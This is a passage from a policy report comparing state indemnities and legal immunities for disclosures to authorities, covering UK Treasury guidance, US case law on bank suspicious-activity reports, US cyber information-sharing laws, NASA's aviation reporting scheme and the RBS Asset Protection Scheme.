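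On 27 October Leigh wrote to the government that his committee would want the period for objections reopened. The government replied a week later that writing to the committee chairs was an alternative to notifying the House, and the consortium took over in November as planned. That argument would be harder to make under the current edition of *Managing Public Money*, which reserves letters to the chairs for confidential or very urgent cases and for times when Parliament is not sitting.

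### American law and the makers of Agent Orange

In the United States, the main obstacle to government indemnities is the Antideficiency Act. It forbids federal officials from committing the government to spend more than Congress has appropriated, or to spend money before Congress has appropriated it, unless another law allows them to. An official who knowingly and wilfully breaks the Act commits a crime. An agency generally cannot give an unlimited indemnity, because the indemnity could exceed any appropriation. It may be able to give a capped one if it has enough money available to pay the maximum. Congress can authorise larger promises by statute, as it did for nuclear accidents in the Price-Anderson Act.

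The broadest exception is Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, which lets the president exempt agencies involved in national defence from many contracting rules. Under an executive order as amended in 1971, these agencies can indemnify contractors against "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks, even beyond the money Congress has appropriated. The head of the agency must approve the indemnity, and the contract must define the risk. A company that handles rocket fuel might qualify, but a software company that wants to tell a bank regulator about a flaw almost certainly would not.

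A contractor without an express indemnity may have to bear the cost of lawsuits over work it did for the government. Hercules and the Wm. T. Thompson Company had no such indemnity when, in the 1960s, the government required them and other chemical companies to make Agent Orange, a herbicide that the US military sprayed in Vietnam. The government set the specifications and used the Defense Production Act, which carried penalties for refusing an order. Veterans later sued the manufacturers over illnesses they blamed on the herbicide. The manufacturers settled in 1984 for $180 million, of which Hercules paid almost $19 million and Thompson about $3 million. The two companies then sued the government to recover these sums and their legal costs.

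The companies argued that the government, by supplying the specifications, had guaranteed that a company following them would not be exposed to claims. They also argued that the government had implicitly promised to cover the consequences when it forced them to make the product. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments by six votes to two in *Hercules v. United States* (1996). It held that the guarantee meant only that a contractor who followed the specifications could produce what the contract required. The Court was unwilling to infer that a contracting officer had made the implied promise, because the Antideficiency Act would have prevented it. It added that Congress would not have needed detailed statutes on indemnities if they could arise by implication.

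Thompson also relied on a section of the Defense Production Act that protects firms from liability for obeying an order. The Court said this section provided an immunity, which might have given the companies a defence against the veterans, but not an indemnity, which would have obliged the government to repay them if they lost or settled. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissented, arguing that the companies should have had a chance to prove at trial that the government had accepted the risk.

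Under the majority's rule, a firm cannot assume that the government will pay for the consequences of an order, including an order to disclose information. The firm needs an express promise from someone with the power to make it. The dissent has some appeal, because the companies had little choice about making the herbicide.

### The terms of the promise

A government that can give an indemnity still has to decide how much of the loss to accept. The table compares the British Treasury's guidance with the standard clause that American agencies use under Public Law 85-804.

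| Term | British guidance | Standard American clause |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: which losses the state covers | Only those it must cover to achieve its aim | Injury, death and property damage from a risk that the contract defines |
| Cap: the most the state will pay | A limit wherever possible | None in the clause |
| Excess: the part of a loss the firm pays first | The firm should keep a share of the loss | The firm pays any deductible on its insurance, and the state covers only what insurance does not |
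| Fee | Normally at least the expected cost | None in the clause |
| Control of litigation | The state should keep rights in any legal proceedings | The state may direct or take over the defence and settlement |
| Forfeiture condition | Varies; the standard indemnity for public board members excludes recklessness and bad faith | Wilful misconduct or bad faith by senior managers removes cover for the firm's own property and for most claims by the government |
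| End date | As early as the aim allows | The promise continues after the contract ends |

The scope of an indemnity for disclosure would need particularly careful drafting. If the state promised to cover "all losses arising from" the supplier's report to the PRA, the supplier could argue that the promise covered the £20 million claim, because the bank would use the report as evidence. The government may have meant to cover only the £5 million claim for breach of confidence.

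British guidance would also make it hard to cover the £20 million claim deliberately. Under the 2023 framework, departments should not indemnify contractors for their own negligence. *Managing Public Money* is less strict and allows it after an assessment of value for money. The Treasury is most reluctant to give the kind of cover sought by a firm that fears a lawsuit over careless work.

An excess leaves the firm with a reason to prevent losses. Britain used one in the Asset Protection Scheme, its insurance for a rescued bank's loans. Governments want to control litigation for a similar reason, because a firm spending public money has little incentive to resist a weak claim. The Agent Orange companies, for example, settled before the courts had fully established a defence for government contractors, and veterans who stayed out of the settlement later lost their cases. But if the state took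 over the supplier's defence, it would be fighting a bank in court while one of its authorities supervised that bank. The supplier might also want to settle quickly to protect its reputation, while the state might prefer to fight to avoid setting a precedent.

A firm would most obviously lose an indemnity for disclosure if the information it gave was dishonest or incomplete. It would reasonably want an exception for innocent mistakes, since it may have to report before it fully understands the problem.

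An indemnity has two end dates, one for the event that causes the loss and one for the claim. The government announced in January 2015 that it was removing Nuclear Management Partners from Sellafield, according to The Ecologist's *Sellafield*. If radiation had injured someone while the consortium was in charge, the claim might have come many years after it left. An indemnity that expired with the contract would have been of little use to the consortium.

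### Putting a price on it

Suppose a firm wants one year's cover against a £500 million claim, and officials think there is a 2 per cent chance of having to pay it. The expected cost is £10 million. According to UK Government Investments' *Charging for Guarantees and Indemnities* (2023), a department should normally charge a fee equal to the expected cost, including administration. The same guide estimates that expected losses make up 50 to 70 per cent of a typical insurance premium, so a commercial insurer might charge £14 million to £20 million. If the firm agreed to pay the first £50 million of the claim, the expected cost to the state would fall to £9 million.

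The state will pay either nothing or £500 million on this promise, never the average of £10 million. The average is still useful for a government that has made many unrelated promises, because its total payments should come close to the total expected cost. HM Treasury therefore tells departments to treat a 1 per cent chance of paying £100 million as equivalent to a 10 per cent chance of paying £10 million. The average is less useful if one payment could overwhelm a department's budget, or if the same event could trigger several indemnities.

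The average is most misleading when nobody knows how large the loss could be. The table shows how adding a small chance of a separate £20 billion catastrophe changes the expected cost, with and without a £500 million cap on each claim.

| Chance of the £20 billion catastrophe | Expected cost without a cap | Expected cost with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | £10 million | £10 million |
| 0.1 per cent | £30 million | £10.5 million |
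| 0.5 per cent | £110 million | £12.5 million |

Officials cannot tell from experience which row is correct. In *Estimating losses for Guarantees and Indemnities*, Ellsmore and Maclaren (2022) give departments a rough rule that after *n* years without a loss, the yearly frequency of losses is probably between zero and 3/*n*. Fifteen years without a loss are consistent with a loss every five years, and lowering the upper limit to 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 years without a loss. Ellsmore and Maclaren advise departments to calculate catastrophes separately and to give ranges, and accept that the outcome may sometimes be fundamentally uncertain.

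The government told Flynn that it could not put a meaningful value on the Sellafield indemnity because the chance of having to pay was extremely small. Flynn replied that the real reason was the enormous size of the possible loss. His explanation was closer to the truth, because even a small probability can easily be multiplied by the loss if both are known.

A cap makes the price much less sensitive to these guesses because it leaves the firm with most of the losses from a catastrophe. Those losses may be the risk the firm wanted to transfer, as they were for the Sellafield bidders. If the firm cannot pay for them, the victims bear them.

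### When the state has to pay

In Britain the department usually pays out on an indemnity from its existing budget. It cannot count on extra money from the Treasury's reserve, because the Treasury expects it to have planned for a reasonable worst case. Parliament still has to authorise the spending through its normal votes on departmental budgets. If the payment cannot wait, the department can ask for an advance from the Contingencies Fund, which covers urgent spending until Parliament approves the money.

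Until then, the liability appears in the department's annual accounts unless it is confidential. UK Government Investments, a state-owned company that advises departments on these risks, publishes a yearly review of all of the risks. One aim of its *Annual Report on the UK Government’s Contingent Liabilities 2026* (2026) is to assess whether the government charges enough for the risks it takes.

Under the American clause, the head of the agency must first find that the amount is just and reasonable. The agency can then pay the contractor or pay the injured people directly. Direct payment could matter a great deal to a small firm. If the software supplier had to pay the bank £5 million and then wait for the government to reimburse it, the supplier might go bankrupt while waiting.

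## Immunity for reports in banking, cybersecurity and aviation

If a supplier had immunity, a court would dismiss the bank's claim, so the supplier would not have to pay the bank and wait for a refund. Banking, cybersecurity and aviation all have schemes that protect people who report problems to the authorities, and the state doesn't pay anyone's damages under any of them. The protections differ, however. For example, the American banking law stops customers from suing over a report, while the aviation scheme mainly limits what the regulator can do to a pilot.

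| Scheme | What goes in | Who sees it | What is barred | What remains punishable or open to a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank reports | Signs of a possible crime by customers or staff | The Treasury, law enforcement, bank supervisors, intelligence agencies | Private claims over the report | The bank's own offences, including failure to report |
| UK bank reports | Suspicions of money laundering | The National Crime Agency and other law enforcement bodies | Private claims over some reports made in good faith, and prosecution for a transaction the agency allows | Failure to report, warning the customer, poor controls |
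| US cyber act of 2015 | Technical details of threats and security flaws | Homeland Security and other federal bodies | Private claims over the sharing, and most use by regulators | Harm caused by the flaw, and certain crimes |
| US cyber act of 2022 | Reports of serious attacks and ransom payments | The federal cybersecurity agency, then other federal agencies | Claims based only on the report, its use as evidence, and most use by regulators | Harm proved by other evidence, and failure to report |
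| US aviation reports | Mistakes and hazards that did not cause an accident | NASA, which publishes an anonymous version | Use of the report by the regulator, and most penalties for inadvertent violations | Deliberate violations, accidents and crimes |

### American banks' reports on their customers

A suspicious activity report is a bank's confidential account of a transaction that may involve a crime. It identifies the people involved and explains what they did and why the bank finds it suspicious. American banks send these reports to FinCEN, the Treasury unit whose allegations led to the FBME case. A bank must file within 30 days of first detecting the suspicious facts, and sometimes must telephone its regulator and law enforcement at once, according to the 2004 Texas ruling *Whitney National Bank v. Karam*.

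Under section 5318(g)(3) of Title 31 of the U.S. Code, a bank that reports a possible violation of law "shall not be liable to any person" for doing so or for failing to tell the customer. The immunity extends to the bank's directors, employees and agents, and applies to both voluntary and compulsory reports. It covers claims under federal law, state law and contracts. An American bank therefore has much better protection than the British software supplier, whose promise of secrecy could cost it £5 million.

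If a report is wrong, the customer bears the loss and may never learn that the report was filed. The bank must not tell anyone involved in the transaction that it has filed a report, and officials may do so only if their duties require it. Under a narrow exception for employment references, a bank that reported an employee for theft may describe the theft to the employee's next bank, but it cannot mention the report.

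The statute expressly preserves civil and criminal actions by any government or agency, so the immunity would not stop prosecutors from charging a bank whose report showed that its own staff had helped money launderers. The authorities can also punish a bank for reporting too little. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $3 billion to the American authorities for failing to monitor customers' transactions and report suspicious ones.

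### The dispute over good faith

The statute does not mention good faith, and American courts have disagreed about whether a bank must sincerely suspect a crime to be immune.

In 1993 First Union, a bank in Florida, gave federal agents the details of two electronic transfers into Patricia Lopez's account. Lopez said the agents had given the bank only "verbal instructions". The agents later obtained a warrant and seized about $271,000. Under a settlement, the government kept about $108,000 and returned the rest. Lopez sued the bank for breaking privacy laws.

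In *Lopez v. First Union National Bank of Florida* (1997), the Eleventh Circuit allowed most of Lopez's case to continue. It found that the statute protected three kinds of disclosure: those of a possible violation of law, those made under the Treasury's reporting rules, and those made under some other legal authority. The warrant counted as legal authority, but the agents' oral instructions did not. First Union argued that a request from agents was itself a reason to suspect a crime. The court rejected this argument because any government demand would then fall into the first category, making the other two pointless. The first category required a "good faith suspicion", and nothing in Lopez's complaint suggested that First Union had one.

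In a second case, decided with the first, BankAtlantic had told agents about unusual movements of money in some accounts. The agents then obtained detailed records of transfers involving nearly 1,100 accounts. According to FFIEC's *FIL 36 98*, a regulator's 1998 letter to banks, the court refused immunity because the bank had not shown that it had determined in good faith that the records it disclosed had any connection to the suspicious activity.

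The Second Circuit took the opposite view in *Lee v. Bankers Trust Company* (1999). The plaintiff, Let Lee, was a managing director at Bankers Trust who had resigned during an investigation into unclaimed money in old accounts. A colleague said Lee had told him to move money that should have gone to the state into the bank's reserves. Lee denied this and sued for defamation, claiming the bank had repeated the accusation in a suspicious activity report. The bank would not confirm that any report existed, and the judges wrote that it "remains a mystery" how Lee could know of one.

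The court held that the bank was immune even if it had acted in bad faith. The statute did not require good faith, and Congress had removed that requirement from an earlier draft. The court also noted that a good-faith requirement would force the bank to prove it had believed what it wrote, even though the law prohibited it from revealing what it had written.

The First Circuit agreed in *Stoutt v. Banco Popular de Puerto Rico* (2003). Banco Popular had reported Stoutt for apparent cheque kiting, a fraud that exploits the time a cheque takes to clear. Prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence. *Bank immunity for reporting apparent crime affirmed* (2003) explains that Stoutt accused the bank of giving the authorities inaccurate and incomplete information. He said the bank knew the transaction was innocent because he had discussed it with the branch manager beforehand. The court accepted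 that its reading might leave some people with no civil remedy. According to JD Supra, it has since reaffirmed the decision, citing a congressional sponsor who wanted "the broadest possible exemption from civil liability".

*Lee* is the more convincing interpretation of the statute. Its practical argument is a little weaker than it looks, because a bank can disclose some of the evidence behind a report. In *Gregory v. Bank One, Corp. Inc* (2002), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana explains that the secrecy rule covers the report and the information in it, but not the supporting documents. A bank could use those documents to show that it had grounds for suspicion, but it still could not show that the report had described them fairly, which was what Stoutt disputed.

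The courts may also disagree less than their language suggests. The Florida banks had given agents customers' records before the present reporting system took effect in April 1996, while the alleged disclosure in *Lee* was a formal report under that system. A court could reasonably give full immunity to formal reports but refuse it to a bank that gives agents access to 1,100 accounts without a warrant. The court in *Karam* noted that *Lopez* has attracted significant criticism, and FinCEN publicised *Karam* as confirmation of the safe harbour in *Federal Court Reaffirms Protections*. But a bank in Florida, Georgia or Alabama, where *Lopez* is binding, would be wise to keep evidence of why it was suspicious.

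Absolute immunity leaves the victim of a malicious report dependent on prosecutors. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime, but only the government can prosecute it, and the victim may never learn of the report.

### Britain's consent system

In Britain, under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, people working in banks and other regulated businesses must report to the National Crime Agency if they know or suspect that someone is laundering money, or have reasonable grounds to. Failing to report is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Warning the customer is a separate offence if it is likely to harm an investigation.

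A bank that suspects its customer's money comes from crime could commit money laundering by making a payment, an offence with a maximum sentence of 14 years. The bank can protect itself by reporting its suspicion and asking for consent before it pays. If the agency does not refuse within seven working days, the bank may go ahead. If the agency refuses, the bank generally has to wait another 31 days, and a court can extend this by up to 186 days. Acting with consent gives the bank a defence to the laundering offence, whereas the American immunity protects the report but leaves the bank open to prosecution over the transaction.

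The customer bears any losses from the delay. In 2006 and 2007 Jayesh Shah, a businessman with interests in Zimbabwe, asked HSBC's private bank to make several large transfers. The bank suspected money laundering, so it reported him and waited for consent, which it received. Shah said that someone waiting for money then told the Zimbabwean authorities he was under suspicion, and that they froze and seized his investments. He and his wife sued HSBC for more than $300 million.

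The High Court initially ruled for the bank without a trial. In 2010, the Court of Appeal reversed this in *Shah v HSBC Private Bank*, holding that Shah could require the bank to prove that someone there had really suspected him, though the suspicion did not have to be reasonable. HSBC won in 2012, after years of litigation and a trial about whether one of its compliance officers had held that suspicion. The trial judge accepted the evidence of the bank's witnesses that the suspicion was real. He also held that the bank's contract with Shah contained an implied term allowing it to refuse a payment while it suspected laundering and had no consent.

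The 2002 Act already provided that such a report did not breach any restriction on disclosing information. That ruled out claims for breach of confidence, but Shah was mainly suing over the delayed payments. In 2015 Parliament added a broader immunity, under which no civil liability arises "in respect of the disclosure" if the bank made it in good faith.

British law thus requires good faith, a condition that Congress deleted and the court in *Lee* refused to restore. A customer can still allege bad faith, and Shah might have been able to bring much the same case under the new rule. It is also arguable whether a delayed payment is a loss "in respect of the disclosure". The immunity covers only "authorised disclosures", which are made by people who might otherwise commit a laundering offence. A bank that reports a suspicion about money it never handles has only the older protection against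 claims for breach of confidence.

Reporting does not excuse weak controls. In 2021 a court fined NatWest about £265 million for failing to properly monitor the account of a Bradford gold dealer.

### Sharing signs of a cyberattack

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that warn the federal government or each other about threats to computer systems. It covers "cyber threat indicators", which are the technical details needed to identify a threat, and "defensive measures" against one. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) gives a malicious website and a new attack technique as examples of indicators. Security flaws also qualify, so an American software supplier could use the Act to report a flaw in a bank's payments system.

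Taking part is voluntary. The government cannot make a grant or contract depend on it, and under the U.S. Code, the Act creates no liability for companies that choose not to share.

The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* sets the conditions for immunity. The supplier must share the information for a cybersecurity purpose and protect it from unauthorised access. Before sharing, it must remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, or use software that does so. If it sends the information to the federal government electronically, it generally has to use a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security. A regulated company may instead write to its own federal regulator about a threat, so a bank could contact its supervisor directly. A supplier with no such regulator might lose the immunity if it e-mailed the FBI.

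The Department of Homeland Security automatically passes the cyber threat indicators it receives from firms to other federal bodies, including the Treasury, the Department of Justice and the Department of Defense. Congress was wary of the military's role, so the U.S. Code allows the president to open a second channel for firms' reports in another department, but not in the Department of Defense or its National Security Agency. Both can still receive indicators submitted through the first channel.

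A court must promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a private company for sharing information in accordance with the Act. Sharing also does not waive legal privilege, so companies get the selective waiver that the courts refused to Qwest, though only for threat information. Agencies must withhold the information from the public, whereas Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act only allows them to. The exchange of threat indicators between companies is also exempt from antitrust law, under which cooperation between competitors might otherwise count as collusion.

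The supplier's contract with the bank is a harder problem. The bar on lawsuits has no exception for breach of contract, but under another section, the Act does not override contracts between private parties. A court would have to decide which provision prevails, so a careful supplier would still ask the bank for permission. A company that receives an indicator from another company must also obey any lawful restrictions that came with it. The Act therefore might not have helped the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing before Anthropic loosened its terms, at least for information that came from Anthropic.

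Regulators cannot use shared indicators to regulate a company's "lawful" activities, including through enforcement action, but they can use the indicators when writing new security rules. Because of the word "lawful", a regulator has some room to argue that a bank which neglected a required safeguard was not acting lawfully. The government may also use indicators to prosecute certain crimes, including computer fraud, identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets.

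Customers who lose money through the flaw can still sue over it. The U.S. Code grants immunity for monitoring systems and sharing information, but not for the careless programming that made the theft possible. The immunity would protect the supplier from the £5 million claim at most.

### A law that keeps expiring

Congress gave the 2015 Act a ten-year term, which ended on 30 September 2025. Companies could still share information but could no longer rely on the Act's protections, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Allowed to Sunset*. The law that ended that autumn's government shutdown revived the Act on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. The Act then lapsed again for a few days. A spending law signed on 3 February extended it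 to 30 September, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). The next stopgap extended it to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

The February law was retroactive to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A company that shared information in October 2025 is therefore now protected, but its lawyers could not have promised that at the time.

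A long renewal has bipartisan support. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want one that lasts until 2035. The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he wants to add a ban on the government pressuring social media companies. His complaint is about the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares the initials CISA with the Act. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the two.

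On 8 December 2026 the House of Representatives introduced another stopgap, which would fund the government until 19 March and extend the Act again, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026). Without that extension, the Act would lapse on 11 December. A longer renewal may become easier in 2027, because Paul will lose the chair when the Democrats take control of the Senate. The White House's AI task force has also discussed how critical industries could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026).

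The repeated deadlines matter most to a company deciding whether to start sharing, because it has to build systems and negotiate agreements that may soon lose their legal protection.

### Compulsory reports after an attack

The 2015 Act is meant to help companies prevent attacks, while the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 deals with attacks that have already happened. Under the 2022 Act, certain organisations in essential industries will have to report a serious incident to the cybersecurity agency within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

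These deadlines are not yet in force. The agency proposed a detailed rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it. The final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still under review in November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only civilian federal agencies have to report to the cybersecurity agency.

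Under the U.S. Code, nobody will be able to sue a company for submitting a report that complies with the Act and the rule. This immunity covers only lawsuits based "solely" on the submission. A separate provision prohibits courts and regulators from receiving the report as evidence, and prevents opponents in a lawsuit from demanding a copy. The same protections apply to drafts and other documents that the company created solely to prepare the report.

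Under such a rule, the bank could not use the British supplier's letter to the PRA in its £20 million claim. It could still obtain the system records and the engineers' e-mails, which were created for other reasons. The rule would also not protect an internal report written for both the board and the agency, so companies have good reason to prepare the agency's version separately.

Federal and state regulators may not use information they obtained solely from these reports to take action against the company. However, a regulator that lets companies satisfy its own reporting rules by filing with the cybersecurity agency can use the report as if it had received it directly. The U.S. Code requires the agency to make reports available to other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours. The agency must remove the victim's name before it shares the information with other companies or the public.

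If a company fails to report an attack and the agency hears of it from another source, the agency can ask the company about it, and an answer has the same protection as a report. If the company does not reply adequately within 72 hours, the agency can issue a subpoena. The U.S. Code allows the agency to pass what it learns from the subpoena to prosecutors and regulators, who may use it against the company. A company that waits for the subpoena therefore loses much of its protection.

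### Pilots, NASA and the ten-day rule

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

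The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a programme in 1975 to collect reports of such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which studies aviation but cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

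Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports. The form has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers, read the report and may telephone the reporter with questions. They send back the strip, stamped with the date, and remove details from the report that could identify anyone. NASA keeps no copy of the strip, so neither the FAA nor a claimant can later obtain the name from NASA. It puts many of the anonymous reports in a public database and alerts the FAA to urgent hazards. Anonymity works well here partly because there are hundreds of thousands of American pilots, and it would protect the software supplier much less.

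A federal regulation prohibits the FAA from using the reports, or anything derived from them, in enforcement. But the FAA may discover the same mistake by other means. Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace and files a report with NASA, and the FAA has seen the aircraft on radar. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rules, and the finding goes on the pilot's record. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot produces the stamped strip and meets the FAA's other conditions.

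To qualify, the pilot must have sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot became aware of it or should have. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not show that the pilot is unfit to fly, and the FAA must not have found that the pilot committed another violation in the previous five years. Waiting to see whether the FAA has noticed is risky, because its letter may well arrive after the ten-day deadline. Pilots therefore have reason to report every mistake promptly, including the many that nobody else would have discovered.

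In *Ferguson v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1982), the Ninth Circuit considered what "inadvertent" means. An airline captain had landed a Boeing 737 at the wrong airport in Wyoming and claimed protection from a penalty because he had reported the mistake to NASA. The court said that a person who turns suddenly and knocks over a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently, but someone who puts the cup on the edge of a table has made a choice, even if he does not want it to fall. The captain had not meant to land at the wrong airport, but the court thought he had been reckless in failing to check where he was, and he lost the protection. The requirement that a violation be inadvertent works much like a forfeiture condition in an indemnity, because it preserves a penalty for carelessness that the scheme might otherwise encourage.

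The scheme excludes accidents and crimes. NASA sends accident reports, with the reporter's name still attached, to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. It sends reports of crimes, such as drug smuggling, to the FAA and the Department of Justice. A pilot who has had an accident therefore gains no protection by writing to NASA, and may supply evidence to investigators.

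There are good reasons to exclude accidents and crimes from the protection. A near miss may be known only to the crew, so the government has to offer them something in return for reporting it. Accidents usually come to light anyway, and operators already have a legal duty to notify the safety board. Accidents also have victims, who may need to know who was responsible, while a near miss seldom leaves anyone with a loss to recover. If the protection covered crimes, a smuggler could escape punishment by submitting a report.

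The NASA scheme protects individuals, and the FAA has a separate programme for airlines and other companies. A company that discovers its own violation can usually avoid a fine if the violation was inadvertent and the company stops it immediately and agrees a lasting solution with the FAA. It must report to the FAA under its own name, normally before the FAA learns of the violation from someone else.

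## Indemnities with reporting duties in bank rescues and nuclear power

A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA may keep their licence, but nobody covers the pilot's financial losses. Governments have promised much more to failing banks and companies that run nuclear sites, by taking on some of their losses. This gives the state its own reason to want accurate information, since it may have to pay for problems the firm doesn't disclose.

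### Insuring a bank's bad loans

In October 2008 the British government bought £37 billion of shares in the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and Lloyds to stop the banking system from collapsing. By January the recession was deepening, and neither investors nor the banks knew what the banks' loans were worth. On 19 January 2009, the day RBS warned of a heavy loss, the chancellor announced the Asset Protection Scheme. The Treasury would insure banks against exceptional losses on loans, mortgages and other assets, which the banks would keep and manage.

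The National Audit Office's *The Asset Protection Scheme* (2010) explains why ministers chose insurance. Nationalising a large bank might have caused a run on the next weakest. Buying the bad assets would have taken longer and needed cash immediately, while insurance required no payment until losses passed an agreed level.

Lloyds agreed to join in March 2009 but raised money from its shareholders instead, and paid £2.5 billion to leave before it had signed a binding contract. RBS was the only bank to complete the deal, on these terms:

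1. RBS put £282 billion of assets into the scheme, about 60 per cent of them outside the UK.
2. RBS bore the first £60 billion of losses, known as the "first loss". A loss counted when a borrower missed a payment, went bankrupt or had to restructure the debt, but not when an asset merely fell in market value.
3. The Treasury would pay 90 per cent of any further losses, after a delay of two years.
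4. RBS paid a fee of £700 million a year for three years and £500 million a year after that. If it left early, it had to have paid at least £2.5 billion in total, or 10 per cent of the capital relief the scheme had given it if that was more.
5. If RBS left before December 2099, when the last of the assets matured, it also had to repay with interest everything it had received from the Treasury.

RBS bore all losses up to £60 billion, so it had every reason to pursue borrowers for bad debts. Beyond that, it bore only ten pence of each pound lost. If losses had reached £80 billion, RBS would have borne £62 billion and the Treasury £18 billion. The Treasury considered setting the bank's share of losses above £60 billion at twenty pence in the pound, but would then have had to put more capital into RBS.

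The repayment rule did more to protect taxpayers. If losses had reached £65 billion and the Treasury had paid out £4.5 billion, RBS would have done better to repay the money and leave than to pay £500 million a year until 2099. The National Audit Office calculated that this would hold until losses reached about £73 billion. Above that level, RBS would have gained by keeping the money and paying the annual fee, and would have had little financial reason to limit further losses.

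### What RBS had to tell the Treasury

The first loss was meant to equal the loss the Treasury expected. RBS would have gained from a low estimate, and it knew the loans better than the Treasury did. The Treasury therefore hired two accounting firms, KPMG and Ernst & Young, to check several million pieces of data about the assets that RBS and Lloyds wanted to insure. Other advisers estimated losses under four possible recessions, and in the most likely one they put the losses on RBS's assets at £60 billion.

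The provisional deal of February 2009 had set the first loss at £42 billion on a larger pool of £325 billion. The bank's share rose from 13 per cent of the pool in February to 21 per cent in November. The National Audit Office attributes the tougher terms partly to the Treasury's better knowledge of the assets. But the economy had also improved, and the Treasury feared that the European Commission would reject the original deal as unlawful state aid.

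Both banks struggled to produce the data on time. RBS had grown by buying other banks and still ran more than 20 computer systems. Where the data was inadequate, the Treasury assumed a worse loss or refused to insure the asset. This gave the banks a strong incentive to find the missing records, without requiring the Treasury to prove that anyone had hidden them.

It still could not rule out fraud by third parties in connection with the insured assets. The Treasury's accounting officer, the official who answers to Parliament for its spending, would not proceed without a formal direction from the chancellor, who gave one.

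Once the scheme began, RBS had to send regular data on the insured assets and quarterly figures for losses and recoveries. The Treasury set up the Asset Protection Agency to oversee the bank. According to the appendices to the National Audit Office report, the agency could order an audit, and it appointed observers to the committee of senior RBS managers that ran the scheme. The two-year delay before any payment gave the agency time to have the bank's claims audited.

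If RBS gave materially wrong or incomplete information, the Treasury could appoint "step-in managers" with power to make decisions about the assets and sell them. It could also suspend or end its payments if RBS broke certain obligations. RBS indemnified the Treasury against other losses that particular breaches might cause. These terms work like a forfeiture condition, but the Treasury could respond in proportion to the breach instead of cancelling the cover over every mistake.

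RBS and Lloyds also promised to lend more, but the Treasury had much less control over whether they did. In the first year, their lending to businesses fell £30 billion short of the targets. The Treasury had considered penalties but decided that none would work.

The scheme covered borrowers' failure to repay, so it would not have paid a customer who sued RBS over something in the loan files. This mattered in the case of the Global Restructuring Group, the unit that handled RBS's troubled business borrowers. The agency reviewed the unit and worked with it to improve credit analysis and risk management. A review for the Financial Conduct Authority later found that the unit had widely mistreated small businesses, and in 2016 RBS set aside about £400 million for refunds and complaints. The scheme's rules required RBS to treat customers fairly, but the agency's main concern was how much the loans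 would lose, which suggests that a state insurer with access to a firm's files may not look for the things a regulator would.

### The exit in 2012

RBS left the scheme on 18 October 2012, as soon as it had paid the minimum fee, and announced that it had never made a claim (RBS 2012). The minister noted that the exit removed a substantial contingent liability from the government's books (Hansard 2012).

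By then the expected loss had fallen from £60 billion to £38 billion. The Asset Protection Agency's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2013) attributes most of the improvement to the recovery in the economy and financial markets. The agency also says its work with RBS recovered several hundred million pounds more from troubled assets, which would be a small part of the £22 billion improvement.

The agency used its formal powers sparingly. It preferred to discuss problems with managers, and sometimes required RBS to hire outside experts. From July 2012 it asked only for data on the portfolio as a whole and cut its risk and investment staff to two people. This was sensible, since the risk had fallen, but it left the toughest terms untested. The Treasury never had to decide whether to withhold billions of pounds from a fragile bank because of a misleading report. It might have found that hard to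 do, since it was trying to prevent the bank's collapse.

The agency put the taxpayers' profit at £5 billion, with £2.5 billion each from RBS and Lloyds. That figure overstates the scheme's success because taxpayers had an 84 per cent economic interest in RBS when the scheme began, so they in effect paid most of its fee themselves. They had also carried a serious risk. The National Audit Office thought that the Treasury's analysis of the RBS fee had been too thin and that a minimum fee of up to £4.4 billion could have been justified, although a higher fee might have weakened the bank.

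### How American reactor owners share the cost of an accident

When American companies first considered building nuclear power stations in the 1950s, they feared that a single accident could ruin them. Private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover. Congress responded by passing the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), the law was meant to make sure there was money for victims and to remove a barrier to private investment.

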